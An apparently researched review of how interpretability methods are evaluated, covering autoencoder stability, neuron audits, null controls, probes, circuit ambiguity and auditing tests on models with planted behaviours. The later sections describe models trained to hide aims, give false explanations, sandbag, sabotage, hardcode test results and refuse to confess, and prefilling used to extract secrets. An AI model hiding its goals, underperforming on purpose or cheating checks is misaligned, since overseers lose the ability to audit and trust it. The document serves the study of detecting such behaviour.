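The top feature for the answer "18" favoured large numbers, especially those above 60, whatever the starting year was, so it would promote 62 even for a war that began in 1790. It had seemed to compare years, because it was most active on later dates in passages full of years, including one in Roman numerals. If it did, its effect should have depended on the starting year, as with the neurons from 2023. Another feature affected the answer only for starting years between 6 and 14.

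The label "greater than" therefore describes the text that activates the top feature better than it describes the feature's effect on the answer. Goodfire's researchers are unsure why, and note that they measured each feature's effect in isolation, although the features act together in the model. They regard the replication as successful because the method found relevant, readable features with little guidance. That is a fair conclusion about finding features, although they chose the clearest ones by hand. The replication is weaker evidence that a graph of one prompt shows how the model handles the whole task.

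### Training the same autoencoder twice

Sparse autoencoders are easier to test by repetition. Their training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", which is unrelated to the model under study. If the features are the model's own units, training with a different seed should produce the same features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. An algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so as to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. A feature has two sets of weights, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activations from it. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both sets led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated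 ones.)

The dictionaries shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M, where each had about 32,000, and 30% in the much larger Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000.

They then trained nine autoencoders on Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each of the others, only about 1% (0.58^8) would have had none. So some features recur reliably while others hardly ever do, and the 42% average describes neither group well.

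Some of the unmatched features are still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 in a test of how well a language model could use the label to tell which passages activated the feature. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. A label can therefore predict a feature's activity well even when a second training run does not produce that feature. This weakens any argument based on a feature's absence. If an autoencoder has no feature for deception, the model may still represent deception, and training with another seed might have produced the feature.

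The percentages also depend on the design of the autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design, found that more than 90% of features recurred. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that features recur more often with ReLU than with the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of features active. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. They also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for all its public autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The shared seed may partly explain the success of a study that matched features between neighbouring layers of those models.

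In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one would appear in a new run. The stable features, those likely to reappear, carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

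As a group, though, the unstable features occupied much the same space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in an artificial example where they knew the true features. The autoencoders recovered the space that certain features occupied but divided it up differently each time. Counting every feature equally therefore understates how repeatable autoencoders are for the parts that most affect the model. Researchers making claims about single features can use the probability of reappearance to decide which ones to trust.

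### The audit of neurons

The problem of seeds doesn't arise with neurons, because they are part of the model and nobody has to train a dictionary to find them. This is part of the appeal of Nick Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He estimates that about another 7% have two related jobs and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The essay describes the audits behind these numbers as preliminary and acknowledges how much they depend on the analyst. The share of neurons with one job changes with how far analysts look into a neuron's weaker activations and what they count as one job. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, and kept the number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

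One of Cammarata's examples shows why the judging matters. An automated tool reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* had several unrelated functions. Many of the seemingly unrelated cases turned out to be places where the next word was going to be "boat", which the tool had missed because it considered only the preceding text. The new description may well be right, but Cammarata arrived at it by looking at those cases, so they can't also confirm it. Another example, quoted in a commentary on the blog thezvi, is more like a prediction. Cammarata described a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words too.

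An OpenAI employee thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history, while Neel Nanda said it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK.

In November Cammarata and his colleagues tested whether descriptions of neurons yield correct predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and write a description of each. A second model, given only the description, distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off. Replacing the neurons' strong activations with values simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

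These are much better evidence than a count of satisfying descriptions, but random text makes the test easy. If a neuron described as "Colorado" responds to any western state, random passages will seldom expose the mistake, whereas passages about Utah would. Accuracy of 95% may also be less impressive when the event is rare, as with the deception detector described earlier. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 100, and the judge misclassifies 5% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones, only 16% of the passages it flags will be strongly active.

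The descriptions also work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's main neurons raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. That result is reassuring about ordinary text, but a small average increase could still include a large one on a few unusual prompts, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

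A separate study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), partly supports Cammarata. It examined how neurons affect the output and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model towards the word "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, one about the writer of the fourth Gospel and the other about a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention John, so an analyst relying on it would have missed what the neuron does.

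If Cammarata's figures are right, a randomly chosen neuron pole in Qwen3-32B probably has a short description. Predicting the model's behaviour is harder because behaviour usually involves many neurons. Suppose a behaviour depends on 50 poles, each with an independent 3% chance of being one nobody understands. The chance that researchers understand all 50 is 0.97^50, or about 22%, and they would still need to know how the poles interact.

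Readable neurons aren't necessarily the best predictors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

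## How often methods seem to succeed when there is nothing to find

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis at the time found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explains that the analysis ran many tests without correcting for their number, so some succeeded by chance.

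The salmon experiment was a null control, a test in which researchers apply a method where there is nothing to find. Null controls help estimate *q*, the chance that an unreliable method gets a prediction right by luck, which determines how strongly a run of successes supports a method.

Interpretability researchers can run such controls more easily than brain scientists, because they can replace a network's weights with random numbers and rerun the method.

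### Labels for a random network

A large dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers often automate both the labelling and the checking. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical procedure. A language model reads up to 15 passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short description. Another model gets the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the feature, and picks out the ones that do. The score is the share of passages it classifies correctly, so guessing earns 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, the second model judges marked tokens instead of whole passages, as in the test that Chen examined. In another, called simulation, it predicts how active the feature will be, and researchers correlate the predictions with the actual activity.

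These scores measure the most modest kind of prediction, that of when a feature will be active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a high score shows that the model has learned anything. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on random versions of the same models. One random version used the model's weights from before training. Others replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread.

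The random networks predicted text very poorly, but in the largest model, the fuzzing scores for features from the trained and random networks largely overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had found that label scores separated trained networks from random ones.

Features from trained and untrained networks differed more than their scores did. One feature from an untrained network was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes, so it apparently tracked the word rather than a meaning. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, while features in untrained networks mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained networks had features that responded to many different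 tokens and still matched their labels well.

A label such as "the word 'trainers'" can be correct, and its predictions about new passages can come true, even when the network has learned nothing, so the label's score is not evidence of a learned concept.

One reply is that a random network inherits structure from its input. Most words and topics are absent from most passages, so a list of activations may be a sum of a few features, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the features' directions and most entries of *z* are zero. If a random layer multiplies *x* by a matrix *W*, the result is *WDz*. This changes the directions but leaves *z* the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover it. Real layers do more than multiply, but in Heap and colleagues' toy experiments random networks seemed to preserve this kind of structure and perhaps to add some of their own.

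Another of their controls supports the reply. When they gave each occurrence of a token a fresh list of random numbers, so that "trainers" never had the same numbers twice, the label scores fell to near chance. So the scoring procedure does detect something real, but the words in the input are enough to produce it. Chess may be different, because a useful concept such as a knight fork isn't necessarily rare as most words are. A 2024 study of chess models found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

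### Random features in a trained network

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact and made part of the SAE random, either the weights that detect features or the weights that rebuild the activations from them. In the version with the best label scores, the rebuilding directions started random and could move only a little during training, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting directions. The team calculated that the chance that any of the 73,728 directions could reach a given true feature was less than one in 10^300.

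The table compares this version with an ordinary SAE of the same design, both trained on Gemma 2 2B. The probing test classifies text by a property, such as whether a review is positive, using only the feature that best indicates it. The editing test swaps feature values between, say, Paris and Tokyo, to change the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan while keeping its answer for the language spoken there as French.

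| Test | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting activity from labels | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Probing with one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Editing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

When the directions were held completely fixed, the rebuilding score fell to 0.57 and the editing score to 0.55, but the probing score was 0.69. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance.

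Korznikov and colleagues say that their random versions "match" ordinary SAEs, which slightly overstates their results. Their headline figures use the best random version for each test. Across several models, layers and designs, ordinary SAEs were significantly better at rebuilding in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20, though the differences were often small.

A feature's label score depends on when the feature is active, which the SAE's detecting weights determine. The version in the table could still learn these weights freely from a real model, so a good label score for it is not so surprising. When the team made the detecting weights random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The label test does respond to randomness in the detecting weights, but it is a poor check on the rebuilding directions, which researchers use when they steer a model.

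Artificial data give a more direct test, because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and made some features much more common than others, as in real text. Four SAE designs each captured about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction of the activations is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

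### Control tasks for probes

A probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then made a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same list of 45. "Cat" might always count as a verb and "run" always as a preposition. The tags have no grammatical logic, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

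selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, the larger one did nearly as well on tags that mean nothing. With its hidden layer reduced to ten units, it still scored 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

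Measuring selectivity can also change which layer of a model looks more informative. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, against 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may be easier to tell apart in the first layer, which would make memorisation easier.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score, meaning the score on random tags, is due to the probe alone. The paper's own probing method scored 74.48%, which made it look like the least selective method, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Each random tag depends only on the word it is assigned to, and activations contain information about which word that is, so a high control score may partly reflect the activations.

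Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents selectivity as a standard baseline. But some recent controls test something different from the original. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) probes models that answer questions about images, and its control assigns each question a random answer from A to D. Selectivity was above 25 points at one position in the model and below 10 at another, which supports the conclusion that the second position carries little information about the answer. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences. On one task, the real probes were almost perfect, while the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, about the 50% expected from guessing.

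In Hewitt and Liang's control, most test words had also appeared in training, so a probe could score better by memorising. If the test questions are new and their labels are random, no probe can do better than chance, however much it memorises, and selectivity is then the probe's accuracy above chance. Such a control can still expose a leak between training and test data, but it doesn't measure a probe's capacity to memorise. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, guard against one common leak by testing each probe only on questions it did not see in training, because activations from the same written-out solution are strongly correlated.

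*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) combines shuffled labels with two other controls. One randomly compresses the activations to 64 numbers, to see how much information survives. The other replaces them with counts of short letter sequences from the text. If a classifier does as well with letter counts as a probe does with activations, the probe has revealed nothing that a reader couldn't have found in the text.

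### Probing a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes keeping the real labels and randomising the network. Researchers run the same analysis on *B* random networks and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means random networks rarely do so well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, just under 5%, and with 100 it is 1/101, just under 1%.

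Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, since much of it is already in the lists of numbers that initially represent each token and survives a pass through random layers.

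A third experiment measured how much a network's layers add to the information in its input by predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The input embeddings of the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through layers with random weights lowered this to about 38% by the final layer, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore added some knowledge of geography, but comparing the predictions only with guessing would have greatly overstated how much.

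Passing this test is only a first step, because it shows that training made a difference but not that the proposed explanation is correct.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

A further problem with circuits is that several incompatible explanations can pass the same test perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

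The team first found 85 circuits that still gave every correct answer when the rest of the network was removed. For each circuit, it then listed the ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with their activity. There were 45,543 interpretations in all, or about 536 per circuit on average.

The team also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could carry out their steps. To test a match, it copied a neuron's value from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the answer changed as the algorithm implied. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different arrangements.

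These numbers overstate how much the explanations disagree. In another XOR network, four algorithms passed, and two of them used the same neurons in nearly the same way. A neuron meant "both inputs are true" in one and "not both" in the other. Still, many of the explanations place the computation in different neurons, and at most one of those can be complete.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling after four gates. In part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the team found 3,209 valid circuits. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had more than one explanation.

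Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could in principle determine its value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which shares three authors with this work, argues that most common interpretability questions are not identifiable, and illustrates the problem with a tiny network. Its input *X* is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, *A* and *B*, both copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Switching off either node leaves the output unchanged, so *A* alone, *B* alone and the two together all reproduce it. Preferring the simplest circuit leaves *A* alone and *B* alone tied, and both are wrong because each omits a node that the network uses.

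Forcing *A* to 1 while *X* is 0 rules out the circuit with only *B*, because the network outputs 1 and that circuit predicts 0. The same test on *B* rules out the circuit with only *A*. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

The remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measure error. They should report the average error over those questions, with its uncertainty, and compare it with the error on random networks. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report them all. When each answer is either right or wrong, one minus the average error is the hit rate, so reporting the average error is close to keeping a track record. Researchers could still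 choose questions that favour their explanation, but readers could see which questions they chose.

### Whether a failed control discredits a method

A method that fails a null control may still predict behaviour. A probe on BERT could classify new film reviews well even if a probe on a random network did equally well. The BERT probe's predictions would count as hits, but someone who only wanted to sort reviews could probably use a simple word-based classifier instead. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. present their results as criticism of the scores, and neither team concludes that SAEs find nothing of value in trained models.

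Each null control estimates how often one kind of prediction succeeds by chance. Tests on random networks measure how easily a label can predict when a feature is active, but not how often a worthless explanation would correctly predict that a trained model will lie or cheat on a task. Estimating that requires a control that tests predictions about behaviour.

Méloux and colleagues consider a similar defence of circuits, that an explanation needn't be the only one as long as it helps people predict and control the model. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This defence is reasonable on the reliability reading, and it may be enough for XOR, because XOR has only four possible inputs and every surviving circuit gets all four right.

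Language models can receive far more prompts than anyone could test. Two circuits that give the same output on every prompt in a study may give different outputs on other prompts, and the study's results can't show which circuit to trust. Physicists can prove that their two versions of mechanics are equivalent, but nobody has a comparable proof for rival circuits in a language model.

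## Tests on models with planted behaviours

To measure how often a tool leads to correct claims about behaviour, researchers need models whose behaviour they already understand. They usually create one by training a specific behaviour into a model. They then give the model to an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour, and score whether the investigator can name it or predict the model's answers. As a baseline, they score an investigator who has the same access but no interpretability tool. The investigator is often another language model, because researchers can repeat the investigation hundreds of times without the answer carrying over from earlier runs.

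### Seven hundred and twenty hidden rules

In April 2026 Zhong and colleagues published Pando, which scores tools on how much they help to predict a model's answers to new inputs. The team trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film or whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten fields, such as a car's price and colour. A random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields determines whether the right answer is yes or no. Because the tree is random, its rule may not make sense. For example, a two-field rule might recommend new cars that cost less than $50,000 and used cars that cost more.

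The investigator sees the model's answers to ten inputs and must predict its answers to 90 others. GPT-5.1 reads the ten examples, plus one tool's output on the same inputs, and writes down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to the remaining inputs. Only the tool's output changes between conditions.

A third of the models learned to follow each answer with a true explanation that names the fields in the rule. Another third learned to give a confident false explanation, based on fields the rule doesn't use. The rest learned only to answer. The investigator gets an explanation by prefilling, which means starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue.

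The simplest interpretability tool in the comparison uses gradients. It calculates how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the numbers representing each word changed slightly, and adds up the results for each field. Relevance patching refines this by modifying the backward calculation through the network. The logit lens converts activations from an intermediate layer into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The remaining tools use SAE features and circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs.

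The table shows accuracy with each kind of extra information, averaged over 240 models per column. The skill score is in brackets, with the ten examples alone as the baseline.

| Extra information | No explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% (0.06) | 81.8% (0.33) | 73.1% (−0.08) |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% (0.19) | 79.4% (0.24) | 78.7% (0.15) |
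| Gradients | 77.9% (0.12) | 75.8% (0.10) | 77.6% (0.10) |
| Logit lens | 74.6% (−0.02) | 72.8% (−0.01) | 75.5% (0.02) |
| SAE features | 74.9% (0.00) | 72.0% (−0.04) | 74.9% (0.00) |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% (−0.07) | 70.7% (−0.09) | 75.5% (0.02) |

For models that give no explanation, relevance patching added about four correct answers in every 90. SAE features made no difference, and circuit tracing slightly reduced the number of correct answers, though by less than the uncertainty in the averages. So attribution graphs can add nothing to ten labelled examples, even though the researchers who built them found them satisfactory for a quarter of their prompts.

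A weaker baseline would have hidden how little SAE features add to the ten examples. Zhong and colleagues report such a baseline for two scenarios, where always giving the more common of the ten answers was right 48% of the time. Against that baseline, SAE features would have a skill of 0.51, but the ten examples alone would have 0.50.

Relevance patching helped most when examples were scarce, and led by about ten percentage points when there were three instead of ten. It was also better at showing which fields the rule used than at predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines the share of the true fields that the investigator named with the share of the named fields that were right. Relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6% to 78.4% for models without explanations. But an investigator who knows the fields in a four-field tree still has to work out what happens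 at each of its 15 branching points. On those trees, every method's accuracy was between 56% and 61%.

### When asking the model is enough

When a model explains itself truthfully, the most effective method in Pando is to ask it. This creates a problem for any test of interpretability that doesn't control what the model will reveal. If a tool helps an investigator find a behaviour that one well-chosen prompt would also have revealed, the tool seems to have uncovered something hidden in the activations, when it has only made up for poor questioning. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder.

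They also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's answer to it. Let *A* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which sees *X* as well. Then

0 ≤ *A*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − *A*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The mutual information *I* measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the explanation gives the complete rule, that person has no uncertainty left, so *I* is zero and no tool can help. When *I* isn't zero, the limit on the gain in accuracy is loose. An output carrying only 0.01 nats could in principle raise accuracy by as much as seven percentage points.

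The limit applies to ideal predictors, and GPT-5.1 isn't one. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program that samples decision trees, keeps those consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. Without using the model's internals, it scored 77.1% on the models without explanations, compared with 75.0% for the language-model investigator without tools. On the models with false explanations it scored 78.5%, almost the same as relevance patching. The program has an unfair advantage because its designers built in the assumption that the rule is a tree. Still, its score shows that the ten examples contained information the investigator didn't use. Part of relevance patching's lead may come from helping GPT-5.1 search for rules that fit the examples, which it does badly. A better investigator might need that help less.

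### Why gradients helped and features didn't

To explain the difference between tools, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores each tool gave to five of the fields in 80 car-buying models. They asked how much of the variation in those scores depended on which field was scored, how much on the field's value, and how much on whether the model's rule used the field. Only the last of these helps predict decisions.

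For relevance patching, whether the rule used the field explained about 56% of the variation in scores, while which field it was explained only 3%. For the logit lens, the figures were 2% and 47%, so its output mostly reflected which field it was scoring, whatever rule the model had learned. The output of the SAE tool version used in the main comparison had almost no relation to any of the three. In a separate check across all ten fields, SAE scores did no better than chance at separating the fields in the rule from the rest.

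This is good evidence that those SAE scores lacked the needed information, rather than that GPT-5.1 failed to understand them. Other SAEs might still supply it. The public SAEs in the test come from the original Gemma 2, before anyone planted the rules, and may have no features for them. Circuit tracing was also at a disadvantage because Zhong and colleagues had to cut its output to about 200,000 tokens to fit into GPT-5.1's input.

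To see whether more effort could get more out of the tools, Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent try 78 versions of the investigator over about 25 hours. The best version scored 82.7% on car-buying models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, and gained 1.4 points on scenarios it had not been tuned on. The agent discarded more than 45 attempts, including ones based on SAE features and attention weights.

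Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the models are small, the rules are artificial and the inputs label every relevant field. Unlike a real auditor, the investigator can't choose its own questions. The researchers argue that the failures are still informative, because tools that fail on an easy, controlled case are unlikely to succeed on a harder one.

### Four teams and one model

An auditing game is closer to practical safety work. Researchers train a model to have a hidden aim, then ask teams to find it without telling them what to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe how the model acquired its aim. Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which automatically score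 a model's answers during training. The study supposedly found 52 preferences that all reward models share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these and to hide that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the aim. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, three successes in four tries give an estimated rate of about 67%, with a 95% probability that the true rate lies between 28% and 95%. This estimate applies only to this model, because all four teams examined the same one. The teams used several techniques, including SAEs, so the result can't be credited to a particular tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that earlier successes on this model depended crucially on access to its training data, which contained the invented study.

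A later game shows how hard it is to get better statistics from human auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes one team that searched ten models for those that deliberately did badly on tests. The researchers decline to estimate a detection rate because there were only ten models and the team could not repeat the exercise once it knew the answers. They tried SAEs and some other promising techniques only after the game had ended. Success at that stage is accommodation, in the sense used earlier, and the researchers write that it is not strong evidence that the same techniques would have won the game, because they already knew which models were underperforming on purpose.

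Automated investigators can repeat the exercise. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. Tests also need to include models with no planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and raised no alarm about two harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and two harmless models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate well. By the same calculation as before, it could be as high as 71%.

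### What an agent does with a tool

AuditBench is a larger test that also uses automated investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than Pando's. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that cheats on impossible programming problems by building in the expected test results. The team planted each behaviour once with documents describing it and once with conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which gave 56 models in total.

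The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in each condition it also had one more tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

Chat alone succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which doesn't use activations, raised this to 58.0%, a skill of 0.35. In this tool, an auxiliary model writes many opening passages, the target model continues them as plain text outside the chat format, and the investigator reads the results. Two similar tools also passed 50%. Tools that use the target model's internals did worse. Five of them raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, a skill of 0.11, on the models that were easiest to audit, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the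 stronger training, they lowered success by three or four points. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

One of Sheshadri and colleagues' case studies, shown alone, would exaggerate the usefulness of SAE features. A model had learned to be sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing particular laws. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when also guided by SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government. The same tool barely helped across all 56 models, and even in this case study three other tools did better, succeeding in 14 or 15 runs.

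Sheshadri and colleagues report that some tools surfaced useful evidence but didn't help the investigator find the behaviour. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it, although the automated version of the same technique was the best tool. Other tools misled the investigator. One adds to the model's activations a direction that should make it more honest, but the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. The investigator pursued these false confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

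The investigator sometimes failed to use evidence that a tool had given it. For the model that cheats on programming problems, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming. The investigator asked the model generic questions about puzzles and code instead of checking whether it hardcodes test results. A more capable investigator might have seen what the features suggested. AuditBench's scores therefore depend on both the tool and the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, so its low scores for SAEs are weaker evidence against the features themselves than Pando's analysis is.

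Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the success rate measures how often the investigator finds one, but not how often it would wrongly report one in a model that has none. With ten guesses, the investigator can also be right by chance, particularly when the behaviour is a common fault such as flattery. A useful null control would have the investigator make its ten guesses without access to the model.

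### Secrets and tools that answer in words

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested whether tools can extract information that a model uses but won't reveal. They trained three kinds of model. One gives hints about a secret word without saying it, as in the game Taboo. Another follows instructions written in Base64, a simple text encoding, and refuses to disclose them. A third gives advice suited to a man or a woman while denying that it knows the user's gender. A small language model tried to guess the secret, with or without help from a tool.

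When the models answered ordinary questions, both the logit lens and SAE features improved the guesses in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues also ran a null control, taking the same readings from the original model, which had no secret. Those readings gave no benefit and sometimes misled the guesser, so in the real test the help must have come from the secret-keeping model. (The Base64 model was a partial exception, because the original could already decode a little.)

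Cywiński and colleagues also asked the models directly for their secrets. Prefilling again worked best. When they started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:", the guesser was right more than 90% of the time about the user's gender and the coded instruction. The internal methods beat the baseline in those two settings but did much worse than prefilling. Nearly every method failed to reveal the secret word. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without activating its secret, which would leave little in its activations to find.

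Newer tools describe activations in sentences instead of listing features. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested one on the same secrets. The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals, and identified the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

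A version of the elicitation confounder also applies to oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. The Taboo test guards against this because the word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. The Base64 test offers less protection because the prompt contains the instruction in encoded form.

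A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a language model's activations without being asked a question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate rebuild, but doesn't directly reward them for being true. They often contain invented details, though their general themes are more reliable.

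In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave NLAs to automated investigators of the model from the 2025 auditing game. To win, an investigator had to discover that the model had learned its odd habits were documented biases of reward models. Investigators without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. That is a skill of roughly 0.1. SAEs trained on general text did not reliably help. Earlier SAEs had helped only when their own training data included the invented documents, so they may have been an indirect way of searching those documents.

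The NLA result is the best evidence so far that a tool can recover a hidden aim from activations alone, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on the layer where earlier research had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer included specific habits of the model but no mention of reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. NLAs raised the success rate when investigators could search all of the training data, but not when they could search only the part that contained the invented documents, because ordinary search already did well there.

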